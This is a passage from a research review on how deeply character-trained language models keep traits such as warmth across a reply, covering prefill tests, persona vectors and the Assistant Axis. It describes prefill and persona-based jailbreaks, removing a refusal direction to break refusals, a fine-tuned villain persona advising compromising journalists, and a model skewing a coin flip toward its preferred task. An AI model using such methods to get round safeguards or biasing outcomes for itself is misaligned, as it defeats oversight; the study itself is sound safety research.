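|---|---|---|---|
| Late divergence on in-character text | Near zero | Low but steady | Near zero |
| Late divergence on out-of-character text | Near zero | Low but steady | High |
| Trained model writes the opening, earlier model the rest | Trait continues | Trait falls to its earlier level | Trait continues |
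| Earlier model writes a plain opening, trained model the rest | Trait stays weak | Trait appears throughout | Trait returns |

Divergence must be measured on out-of-character text to distinguish a shallow trait from a persistent one, because the earlier model will continue a warm tone in in-character text either way. For the swaps between models, judges should see and score only the text after the swap, so that a friendly greeting in the opening doesn't affect their scores.

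A finer version of the swap would show how many token choices matter. *Sparse but Critical* had a base model solve mathematics problems, but replaced some of its tokens with the trained model's at points where the two diverged. About 38 substitutions per solution, under 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to the trained model's level of about 25%. Accuracy rose gradually as more substitutions were allowed. In the same test, a shallow trait should reach full strength after the first few substitutions, while a trait spread across the response should strengthen gradually.

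Researchers could also measure trait information directly by sampling and scoring endings, as for harm information. For curiosity, an automatic classifier could help with the scoring. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), GPT-4 scored 0.89 to 0.93 out of 1 at identifying follow-up questions when given examples, though each dataset contained only 9 to 47 such questions.

The result could depend on the choice of prompts. Kempf and colleagues studied a model trained to assume that its users were female, and both of their main methods missed this on ordinary prompts because the assumption hardly ever surfaced. A test of candour likewise needs prompts for which the honest answer is unwelcome. It should also align replies at the point where the judgement is due, since this comes at a different token in each reply.

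## Do character-trained models stay in character when the context pulls them out?

In ordinary chat, character-trained models mostly stay in character even when the context pushes against it, at least among the small open models that outside researchers can train and test. The same models lose much of their character when they work as agents. The most direct test of token depth would make a character-trained model continue a reply that begins out of character, but nobody seems to have published one.

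Much of the evidence comes from the personas that Maiya and colleagues trained and released, and their training method affects what the tests can show.

### How Open Character Training works

Maiya and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, which their developers had already tuned as assistants. For each of 11 personas, they wrote a constitution, here a list of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous persona is "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". The loving persona is closest to warmth, and the flourishing persona, which tells hard truths and puts humanity's wellbeing first, is closest to candour. No persona is mainly about curiosity.

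Training begins with distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts in character with the constitution in its system prompt. Maiya and colleagues also prefilled the teacher's private reasoning with a sentence about expressing its traits, but they left the reasoning out of the training data. The student answers the same prompts without the constitution, and DPO then trains it to favour the teacher's replies over its own. For stability, the researchers added a per-token KL divergence penalty, which should discourage very large changes at any single position.

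In the next stage, introspection, the distilled model writes about itself. It answers ten prompts, such as requests for a Wikipedia-style biography and a letter to an earlier version of itself, 1,000 times each. Two copies of the model also hold 2,000 conversations of ten turns. The final step is supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 transcripts. For each model and persona, distillation used about 6 million tokens and introspection about 8 million.

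Lambert (2025), who co-wrote the paper, writes in *Opening the black box of character training* that character is easy to imprint with such methods and that the hard part is making data that matches the intended personality.

Neither stage is designed to teach recovery. The teacher's replies are meant to be in character throughout, the student's are plain throughout, and both speakers in the self-conversations have the same persona. By contrast, Qi and colleagues trained recovery with examples that joined harmful openings to refusals. A character-trained model that returns to its persona after plain text has therefore generalised beyond the kind of example it was trained on.

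### One refusal in several voices

The character-trained Llama models declined to help with buying steroids. The casual version's refusal used the phrase "not really comfortable" and recommended seeing a healthcare professional. The refusal from the protective version, which was trained on the flourishing constitution, discussed legitimate medical uses and offered information about legal alternatives. The poetic version's refusal described rivers carving stone through patient persistence.

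Every version shared the decision to refuse, but that decision and the manner of refusing could have different token depths. If someone prefilled the sarcastic model's reply with the start of a helpful answer, the model might go on to name a supplier and stay sarcastic, or it might refuse in a flat, neutral tone. A harmfulness judge would detect only the first failure and a persona classifier only the second, so refusal rates after a prefill can't substitute for measuring character.

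Maiya and colleagues use the example to argue that character training changes manner more than content. The printed excerpts omit the openings of the character-trained replies, so we can't tell whether these models still decide in their first few words, as the original Llama did.

### Telling the model to drop the act

Maiya and colleagues tested whether the personas were more than role-play. They had each model answer 500 prompts outside its training data, then repeated the prompts with one of eight instructions added. Some instructions appeal to the model's identity, such as "Only respond in a way that feels most like you." Others specify a manner, such as a neutral tone or the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

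A classifier guessed which of the 11 personas had produced each reply. The researchers scored its guesses with F1, which for one persona is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the classifier's attributions to a persona that were correct, and R is the share of that persona's replies that the classifier labelled correctly. Random guessing among 11 personas would give about 0.09, and perfect labelling would give 1.

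Full character training had the highest average F1 across the three models, ahead of distillation alone. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often reverted to a generic assistant. Activation steering, which shifts a model's internal states toward a persona as it writes, maintained the persona much better than prompting in Llama and Gemma, but did poorly in Qwen.

The average combines two kinds of success. A model that has learned sarcasm as its normal voice can follow the instruction "respond in a way that feels most like you" by staying sarcastic. If it also stays sarcastic after a user asks for a neutral tone, it fails to follow the request. The trait is robust in both cases, but a developer would probably want only the first.

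The classifier also has no category for a plain assistant, so it must assign every reply to a persona. A reply with one sardonic remark at the start might be classified correctly and score the same as a reply that was sarcastic in every sentence. The judge prompt in *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) makes finer distinctions, giving 1 for a single isolated or ambiguous cue and 4 for a response consistently organised around the persona. But it still gives the whole answer one score, so if a trait faded over several paragraphs, the score wouldn't show where.

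A system prompt can also ask for a different character rather than a neutral one. *Side Effects of Character Training*, by anonymous authors, tested the released Qwen models for the loving, sarcastic and misaligned personas. The researchers gave each model each of the three constitutions as a system prompt, for nine combinations. A group of language models then compared the models' answers to moral dilemmas and judged which better fitted a given constitution.

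| Constitution used for judging | Variation explained by training | Variation explained by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Loving | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Sarcastic | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| Misaligned | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| All three together | 78.5% | 21.5% |

Training usually mattered more than the prompt, but a loving prompt undid most of the misaligned model's behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model's earlier training as a helpful and harmless assistant, or its pretraining, favours the loving character. If so, some of that character's apparent persistence predates the character training. The percentages in each row add up to 100, so there is no separate share for interactions, such as one trained persona resisting one particular prompt.

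A trait confined to the opening could pass all of these tests, because the model still chooses its own first words.

### A plain first turn

Maiya and colleagues call their next test a prefill attack. The original model, without character training, answers a user's request in its usual assistant voice. The user then says, "Tell me more", and a character-trained model writes the second reply. The classifier scores only that second reply. The table shows F1 averaged over the 11 personas.

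| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The earlier conversation was in a plain assistant's voice, but the trained models' persona was still easy to recognise in the next reply. This is good evidence that they do more than copy the style of the conversation. After distillation alone, the models returned to the assistant's voice more often.

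The plain turn seems to have lowered the fully trained models' F1 scores very little. In May 2026, researchers who replicated the work measured F1 on first replies to ordinary prompts, with no earlier turn. They got 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma, about the same as the scores after a plain turn. The comparison is rough because they used 300 prompts and left out the misaligned persona.

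The gain from introspection has several possible explanations. Maiya and colleagues suspect that the transcripts teach the model details of its character that the constitution doesn't mention. But the gain could also come from the 8 million tokens of training that introspection adds. Introspection is also the only stage with multi-turn conversations, since each distillation example is a single prompt and reply, so the models may have learned to keep their persona in later turns. Running introspection with the self-descriptions but not the self-conversations would help separate these explanations.

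The test can't settle token depth, because the out-of-character text is in an earlier turn and the trained model begins a fresh reply. We can see the problem with the earlier example of a warm or plain opening followed by nine passages. Suppose training makes the model open warmly 95% of the time, whatever came in the previous turn, and changes nothing after the opening. Each later passage is still warm with probability 0.8 after a warm opening and 0.2 after a plain one, exactly as before training. In the second reply, the share of later passages that are warm will be

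0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

This model would look robustly warm on the "Tell me more" test. If someone instead supplied a plain opening and the model continued the same reply, the share would fall to 0.2, matching the untrained model. Only the second result would show that training had affected just the opening.

Given the first section's argument about recovery, the test shows that training changed predictions somewhere in the second reply. It doesn't show whether the predictions changed only in the first five tokens or throughout the reply.

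### A plain start to the same reply

No one seems to have published an experiment that starts a character-trained model's reply with out-of-character text and measures whether the trait comes back. Nor does anyone seem to have published trait scores by token position for any such model, including the released checkpoints from Open Character Training.

Two projects come close to testing this. In one, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), models judge whether someone else supplied the opening of their reply. One model, after describing a deep blue colour, wrote that its first sentence seemed "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". The experiment tests whether models recognise their own text and doesn't score traits. But it suggests a difficulty with using prefills to test character, because a model that detects an opening it didn't write might change its tone for that reason.

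*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how fully a model takes on a persona. It lists prefills among its identity tests but doesn't report a separate result for them.

The missing experiment is one of the model swaps described earlier, and it would be fairly easy to run because Maiya and colleagues have released their trained weights and the original models are public. A researcher could give both the trained and original models the first 5, 10, 20 or 40 tokens of the original model's plain reply and have a classifier compare the continuations.

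The existing classifier was trained on complete replies, so it would need retraining on continuations. The researchers would also have to account for length, because the start of a short factual answer may leave little room for personality to return. They could use separate weights for distillation to check whether introspection helps as much within a reply as in the next turn.

Another gap is that the published tests of Open Character Training cover only models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, as *a list of research directions in character training* points out. The list also suggests new robustness tests, such as comparing the values a trained model shows across many scenarios with those in its constitution.

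### Emails written during agent tasks

The May 2026 replication also tested the personas outside chat, using the models as agents that work through a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a calendar or an email program. The researchers gave each model a long system prompt listing the tools, then a task. They simulated the tools' responses until the model sent an email, then ran the same persona classifier on the body of that email.

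For fully trained models, F1 fell from 0.86–0.94 in chat to 0.29–0.55 in the emails. After distillation alone, the email scores were 0.18–0.26, while the original models scored close to chance. Character training therefore still had some effect in agent tasks, and introspection still helped, but much of the persona was missing. The drop varied a lot between personas.

Some of this might have come from the email format rather than the agent task. People don't expect jokes or verse in a business email, and a model writing on a user's behalf has good reason to keep its own personality out. The classifier was also trained on chat replies, so it could have missed a persona that came through differently in emails.

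In a follow-up to test both possibilities, the researchers removed the agent instructions from the system prompt and asked the model to draft the email instead of sending it. Most of the drop came from the agent setting, and a smaller part from writing an email. The classifier could evidently recognise the personas reasonably well in emails that the models wrote in chat.

The result is evidence that the training affected the model only in a narrow range of contexts, which is a separate issue from token depth. If training had changed the model's predictions only after chat-like prompts, a persona could show in every sentence of a chat reply and still be absent from an agent's emails. The study compared whole texts from two settings, so it didn't measure differences between early and late positions in either.

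A shallow trait might still contribute to the drop. The body of the email is one field in a structured tool call, so the model writes code-like text before the first word of the email. If its persona usually depends on the first few tokens of output, the tool-call text has taken their place. A useful control would keep the long agent prompt and its tools but ask for an ordinary chat reply. If the persona returned in full, the output format would be the likely cause, and if it didn't, the agent prompt itself must suppress the persona.

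Some trained tendencies carry over more widely. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that character training made models substantially more risk-averse. Where the training succeeded, the preference held when decisions were presented differently, and it extended from money to other resources. This doesn't contradict the email result, because choosing a cautious option is a different kind of behaviour from keeping a voice in prose. A character's preferences might carry over to settings where its voice doesn't.

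The starting model also matters. In the same work, Gemma models took on the trained character much more readily than Qwen models, although all of them could follow a constitution in a prompt. Lambert describes Qwen's personality as more rigid and harder to edit than Llama's or Gemma's. This fits Qwen's lower scores on the "Tell me more" test. The risk experiments suggest that the amount of training matters more than most details of the constitution, so a weak persona may sometimes just need more training.

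### Prompted and fine-tuned personas

Comparing prompts with training gives a different result in larger models. Berczi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in several ways: examples in the prompt, a short system prompt, ordinary fine-tuning, and "gated" fine-tuning, which links the persona to special tags in the user's message.

Persona-adoption depth measures whether the model identifies as the character and keeps doing so when asked to step out of it. Value drift measures how far the model's behaviour on value-laden questions moves towards harm. Both are scored from 0 to 1.

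| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Persona-adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Gated fine-tuning, with the tags | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version made from examples refused, while the fine-tuned version suggested finding something compromising in the journalists' past. A convincing self-introduction is therefore weak evidence of how the persona will behave later in the conversation.

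The high score for a system prompt seems to conflict with the finding by Maiya and colleagues that prompted personas break easily. Model size could explain some of the difference, because GPT-4.1 may follow a system prompt much more reliably than a model with 8 billion parameters. Voldemort, a famous and flamboyant villain, is also easier to identify and imitate than a nonchalant assistant. Maiya and colleagues also used a different fine-tuning method, preference training followed by thousands of introspective transcripts, so the Voldemort result doesn't show that their method is weaker than a prompt.

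The prompt's wording also affected how much of the character the model took on. With only "You are Lord Voldemort." as its system prompt, GPT-4.1 still scored 0.85 for adoption, but its value drift was 0.18, compared with 0.56 to 0.66 for the four longer versions that told it to stay in character. As with the URIAL prompt for base models, a high score from a prompted persona is not evidence about the depth of training.

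Gated fine-tuning gives a clearer parallel with the agent emails. The same weights scored 0.59 for adoption with the special tags in the prompt and close to zero without them. Training can therefore tie a persona to a format so closely that a few tokens in the prompt switch it on or off. The personas in Open Character Training may have become partly tied to the chat format in the same way, though unintentionally.

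Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted personas far more than the other models. Under a system prompt, its adoption score was 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama-3.3-70B. It rarely refused the identity questions outright, and mostly kept answering as its usual self. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character and safety training is the likely cause. That is plausible, and it would mean a trained character can persist when a prompt asks for a different one. Testing this explanation would require a version of Claude from before that training.

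These scores are preliminary. Most combinations of model, persona and method used only eight samples per question, although the four in the table used 32. Small changes in a question's wording could also change the score a great deal. On one question about stepping out of character, the gated model scored 0.80 with a leading version and 0.00 with an open one. Berczi and colleagues base their main scores on the open versions. Rescoring the Voldemort results with a second judge changed adoption by no more than 0.01 and left the order of the methods the same.

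### Building a persona during pretraining

A persona might hold better if a model learned it before becoming an assistant. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) by training models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch. They added first-person reflections, averaging 53 tokens, to about 10% of the pretraining documents. In each reflection, the intended persona comments on the preceding text in line with a constitution. Later training on 300,000 conversations, which they call persona binding, connected this persona to the assistant.

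The paper describes one version as aligned "from token zero", meaning from the start of pretraining, not from the first token of a reply. Another version was trained on the same reflections only in the last phase of pretraining. All the versions then had the same assistant tuning, so differences between them reflect whether and when they were trained on the reflections.

The 3-billion-parameter models chose safe actions in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points more often when reflections started early in pretraining than when they started late. For smaller models with less training, the gap was only about 4 points. On hard questions about the constitution, the gap doubled from about 7 points in the smaller models to 14 in the larger ones. Against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, reflections in the last phase of pretraining worked at least as well as starting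 early.

Minder and colleagues then disrupted the finished models by changing the marker that normally introduces the assistant's reply and by removing the direction in the models' internal states associated with refusal. Both changes broke refusals in every model. Changing the marker barely affected the models' values, and the models with early reflections remained the best aligned even without the refusal direction. Minder and colleagues conclude that values sit deeper than refusals.

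The two measurements differ in sensitivity, though. For values, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to fixed answer options. For jailbreaks, they sampled five replies in most tests and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. If a model complied in 20% of independent samples, 67% of requests would count as successful attacks. The scoring could be part of why refusals look more fragile.

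The probabilities for fixed options also measure a single choice at the start of an answer. They don't show whether the model would express the same values throughout a long reply, or return to them after a bad opening. "Deeper" here means harder to remove, which is a different property from token depth.

The link between the persona and the assistant was also fragile, since the advantage on moral dilemmas appeared only when the later conversations matched the style of the pretraining reflections. Some content carried over without that match. When Minder and colleagues removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model with pretraining reflections still cited that article 21% as often as before, on average, while a model without the reflections never cited it.

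Further fine-tuning weakens character even when it is unrelated to character. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured 24 traits before and after such fine-tuning. In Qwen3.5-9B, the traits tended to drift back towards the base model. The correlation between this drift and the original difference between the base and tuned models was 0.88, or 0.72 after allowing for each trait's starting level. One interpretation is that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of what the model learned as an assistant.

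Minder and colleagues found a similar weakening after training on 60,000 chemistry examples. Their models' values became less aligned, though the models with early reflections remained more aligned than the others. Every version also became much worse at refusing, with the success rate of direct harmful requests rising from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training brought that rate back to about 2% and restored most of the lost value alignment.

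## Are traits represented inside the model throughout a reply?

Researchers can detect traits such as sycophancy in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each token to predict the next one. They have measured these activations just before a reply begins and, more often, averaged them over the whole reply. Neither measurement shows whether a trait is as active at the two-hundredth token as at the fifth. Models also represent refusal and harm internally, yet their refusals can fail after a few words of compliance. So finding a trait in a model's activations is weak evidence about its token depth.

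### Finding a trait's direction

In each layer, the activations at one token form a list of thousands of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. The difference between the average point for replies with a trait and the average for replies without it gives the trait a direction. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find it. Given a trait and a short definition, software writes prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, and the model replies to both. The trait's direction, or persona vector, is

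v = average activation over replies with the trait − average activation over replies without it

The researchers checked their vectors by steering two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the sycophancy vector made the models flatter the user, and adding the evil vector made them talk about unethical acts, so the vectors can cause the behaviour as well as accompany it. The researchers mainly studied evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts, and ran further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Politeness overlaps with warmth, and sycophancy is close to the opposite of candour, but curiosity was not among the seven traits.

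To test whether the vectors predict behaviour, the researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. When a prompt led the model to show the trait, the vector was already active before the reply began. But these prompts told the model how to behave, so part of that activity may represent the instructions. *Neural Transparency* (2025) takes a similar reading at the last token of a system prompt and compares it with the trait level the prompt asked for. Neither test shows how far into a reply the trait lasts.

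Persona vectors also help explain some effects of training. When the Anthropic researchers trained models on flawed data, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems, the models showed undesirable traits in other conversations. Adding a trait's vector during this training limited the change, because the training no longer had to shift the model toward that trait.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that LoRA training can learn to add one fixed vector to the activations at every token. A trait learned this way would reach the whole reply, an extreme case of how shared weights can spread a trait across tokens. But training won't necessarily learn a fixed vector, and adding the same vector can change the next word a great deal in one context and hardly at all in another.

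### An average has no position

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, build on Anthropic's method and average the activations over all the tokens the model generates. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 traits, does the same. The average alone can't distinguish a shallow trait, represented mainly in the first few tokens, from one spread across the reply. In a 100-token reply, for example, a reading along the trait's direction of 10 for the first ten tokens and 0 afterwards averages 1, and so does a reading of 1 at every token.

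Researchers choose which tokens to compute a trait vector from, so the fact that they usually use the whole reply doesn't show that the trait is represented throughout it. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes three versions of each vector, from the whole prompt, the last token of the prompt and the whole reply, and uses the reply version in its experiments.

A reading at a single late token would be more useful, but it would be hard to interpret because a model represents both the text it has just processed and the text it is about to write. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) studied features, which are directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in the activations. In a set of example texts, a feature for agreeableness responded to words such as "gently", "empathy" and "compassion", while one for conscientiousness responded mainly to full stops. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) also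 found both patterns, and interpreted the peaks at boundaries as a response to the meaning of the preceding clause.

So a warmth feature that is active at token 200 may only be responding to kind words at token 190. As with per-token divergence, we would need to compare the model with its predecessor on out-of-character text.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, recorded features in Gemma 3 4B at specific positions, most of them outside the reply: the five tokens between the user's turn and the model's, "you" in the user's message, and "I" in the reply. The model answered as itself, as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or by telling a story.

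At the last token before the reply, 18 features in an early layer passed the researchers' filters, compared with 90 in a late layer. Many of the additional features affected tone or introduced a subject such as animals or teaching. The model has evidently represented a good deal about its manner before it starts writing. That could help it start in character or stay in character, but we can't tell which from these measurements.

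### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the same kind of subtraction to a whole persona. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and answer 240 questions in each. For every role, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of the replies in which the model took on the role. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself minus the average over the roles it fully adopted. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the assistant's end of the axis, while roles such as ghost and bard lie near the other.

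Much of this structure exists before alignment tuning. When Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma the tuned model's replies, the main directions of variation between roles were nearly identical in the two models. They also used the axis from tuned models to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B while those models completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant made the completions describe therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often.

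Completions of "I would describe myself as" shifted towards words like "friendly" and "kind", but in Llama they also mentioned being creative, curious or open-minded less often. Moving towards the assistant's end of the axis may therefore increase warmth but reduce curiosity, so the axis isn't a proxy for every trait a developer wants in an assistant.

In conversations of up to 15 turns with other models playing the users, all three target models stayed near the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing help. They drifted well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. Across models, position on the axis in one turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful replies to a harmful request in the next turn.

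The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but it poorly predicted the change from the previous reply. A model that has drifted during an emotional conversation might therefore return to its default manner if the user asked for help with a spreadsheet, so drift need not mean that a character fades as the conversation gets longer. Models also differ in how they leave their default manner. Danilov and colleagues identified features associated with an immersed, theatrical way of writing, which sometimes became active even when the model was answering as itself. These features became active at once in Gemma, but gradually over several turns in Llama.

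Lu and colleagues then limited the drift with activation capping, which corrects the activation h whenever it falls too far from the assistant's end:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it, and τ is the lower limit. If τ is 10, a position of 7 moves up to 10 and a position of 12 stays the same. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-play data, which is close to the normal assistant's average, and applied the limit in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

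Capping cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, so the position on the axis evidently helps cause the behaviour. But the researchers applied the cap at every token, so we don't know how much of the benefit came from capping the opening tokens. Capping only the first five tokens, and then only the later ones, would test this fairly directly.

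### How earlier tokens carry a persona forward

Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments that address the question of position more directly. Both used Qwen 3 32B and a conversation from Lu and colleagues that gradually leads the model to describe itself as conscious. In the first, they applied the cap only while the model was writing. The model then stayed near the assistant end of the axis during its own turns, but the readings during the user's turns hardly changed. This suggests that the persona doesn't stay active while the model processes the user's text.

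A transformer stores information from every earlier token and uses it to predict the next, so this stored information could carry a trait through a reply. Beckmann and Butlin shifted the stored activations for the model's own tokens by about 15% towards the assistant persona, without changing the text of the conversation. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited model called itself a language model every time. On 12 other questions, a judge's score for the conscious persona fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

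This seems to conflict with the finding that the latest message matters most, but "who are you?" gives the model little information, so it may rely more on its earlier replies. The result also suggests how an opening could affect the tone of a whole reply, since later tokens draw on the activations stored at earlier ones. But the edit covered all of the model's previous turns, so we would need to edit only the opening of a single reply to see how much it contributes. We would also need to repeat the test on more models and conversations.

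### Traits that form early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released intermediate versions. They tested four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. An unfinished base model can't follow a system prompt, so they described a character called Alex instead and turned each question into a situation Alex might face.

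The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Traits developed at different rates. The vector for evil soon reached its full effect, whereas the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. The early vectors at first had a similarity of about 0.3 to the final ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, but they could already steer the fully tuned model. The main results also held in Apertus-8B, a second open model with different training data.

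Steering with the vectors brought out less impoliteness after supervised fine-tuning, but it brought out less evil and sycophancy only after DPO. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and later training "only tunes its volume".

That conclusion fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, and both are compatible with any token depth. Tuning could strengthen a trait at every token or only in the opening ones, and the researchers' averages would not distinguish the two. The researchers also steered the model throughout its reply, which shows that sustained steering works but not that ordinary training has a similarly sustained effect.

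### Traces of a persona in unrelated text

A different approach compares the models' next-token scores, which is closer to measuring token depth. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran a fine-tuned model and its predecessor over the same ordinary web text. At each position they listed the roughly 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning had raised most, then counted how often each token appeared across the lists.

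They applied this to a persona trained with the method of Maiya and colleagues to love mathematics. The word "mathematics" was on the list at 79.5% of positions, and "calculus" at 61.1%. Words for mathematics in Spanish, Russian, Korean and Chinese also ranked near the top, which suggests the training strengthened the concept of mathematics and not just the phrases in its examples.

The usual settings cover the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts. If training had affected only the first five positions, no token could appear on more than 17% of the lists. So the change extended beyond the first five positions, and it occurred without a conversation. This is some of the most direct evidence that character training can alter predictions at many positions.

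These counts come from web pages, where a token's position isn't equivalent to its position in a reply. They combine all positions, so they don't show whether the effect weakens with distance. A rise in score can also be too small to matter. Raising a token's score by 3 multiplies its odds by about 20, but a word with a one-in-a-million chance would still appear only about once in 50,000 tokens. The increase would add about 0.00004 to the divergence at that position. This may be why a persona can leave traces in unrelated text but be hard to recognise in an agent's emails.

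A love of mathematics also has an obvious vocabulary, which candour lacks. But the method can detect how a model writes as well as what it writes about. In a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". Kocher and colleagues could adapt the method to token depth by running it on plain replies and counting separately at each position.

### Does tuning select a character?

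*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory that would explain why so much of this structure exists before tuning. A base model has to learn to simulate the people and characters who might have written a text in order to predict it well. Tuning then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the tuned model behaves.

If the model is simulating a warm character, it should predict warmth in the last sentence as much as in the first, which suggests that traits are deep. But a model that infers a character from text can also revise that inference as the text goes on. Marks and colleagues make this point about jailbreaks that force a reply to open with agreement. The model then infers that the Assistant is complying and continues accordingly.

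The theory can therefore support either view, depending on how strongly tuning favors one writer. Suppose a model considers only two writers, one warm and one reserved. The warm writer's sentences are warm 80% of the time, and the reserved writer's 10% of the time. Before tuning, the model gives the warm writer a 50% chance. Light tuning raises this to 95%, and heavy tuning to 99.9%. The model updates this probability by Bayes' rule after each sentence. The table shows the chance that the next sentence is warm.

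| Text so far | Before tuning | Light tuning | Heavy tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 77% | 80% |
| Three warm sentences | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Three plain sentences | 11% | 22% | 74% |

After three plain sentences, the warm character is almost completely gone in the lightly tuned model but persists in the heavily tuned one. Yet the two models look much alike when they write their own openings, and on warm text neither differs from the untuned model. In this example, tuning changes only the initial probability of the warm writer, and whether the trait is shallow or persistent depends on that probability.

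The example assumes that tuning only shifts the model's beliefs about who is writing, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong. In one of their tests, a user's message says that a coin flip will decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it dislikes, and the model has to continue the user's message. In the example they give, it wrote the outcome it preferred 88% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, its base model produced the two outcomes about equally often. So tuning had changed predictions in the user's turn, before the assistant's reply begins.

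Their other examples are mixed. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 began its answer with "No", then corrected itself and apologised. It recovered from a bad opening, though one it had produced itself. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a set of dangerous instructions, with no conversation around it, the model always changed the subject. Avoidance of harm can evidently also appear outside the first few tokens of a reply, at least in that model and for very severe harms.

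### Refusal has a direction too

An internal direction for a trait is not evidence that the trait is deep, because refusal is shallow and has one too. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They calculated it by subtracting the average activations for harmless instructions from those for harmful ones. Removing this direction as the models wrote sharply reduced refusals, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests, including one about the benefits of yoga.

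One of the 13 models was Llama-2-7B-Chat, the main model in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. So the same model can have an internal direction that controls refusal and still often fail to refuse once its reply has started badly.

Refusal seems to be prepared before the reply, and traits expressed throughout it, mostly because researchers measured them at different tokens. Arditi and colleagues read the refusal direction from the tokens between the user's instruction and the reply, while researchers usually average traits over whole replies. But persona vectors are also active before the reply, and Arditi and colleagues removed or added the refusal direction at every token, just as others do when they steer traits.

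Later work suggests that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Safety refusals were closer to one another than to refusals made because the model lacks an ability. *Minionese* (2026) summarises evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak suppresses its refusal.

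Traits and refusal may differ more in where their representations come from. Persona vectors form early in pretraining, whereas Marks and colleagues note that the few features specific to tuned models often concern behaviours such as refusal. This difference doesn't establish the token depth of either.

Zhang and colleagues' work on harmful prefills shows the clearest gap between what a model represents and how it behaves. They read the activations of several models at different points in harmful and harmless replies. When they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, a classifier reading the activations at that marker could almost always tell the two kinds of reply apart, even deep into the reply, while a simple classifier at the last token of the reply so far was much less reliable. With the marker inserted, models with good safety training also usually stopped and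 refused.

These models could recognise harm late in a reply, but in ordinary writing that recognition had little effect on the next word. The same could be true of a trait. A model might represent the Assistant as warm at token 200 and still continue a cold reply coldly. For a small push along a direction, the effect on the next token is roughly

change in log-odds ≈ size of the push × sensitivity at that position

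A persona vector can measure how far training has shifted the model's activations. Token depth also depends on how sensitive the output is to that shift. This sensitivity may be high at the start of a reply and low once the text has gone in a different direction.

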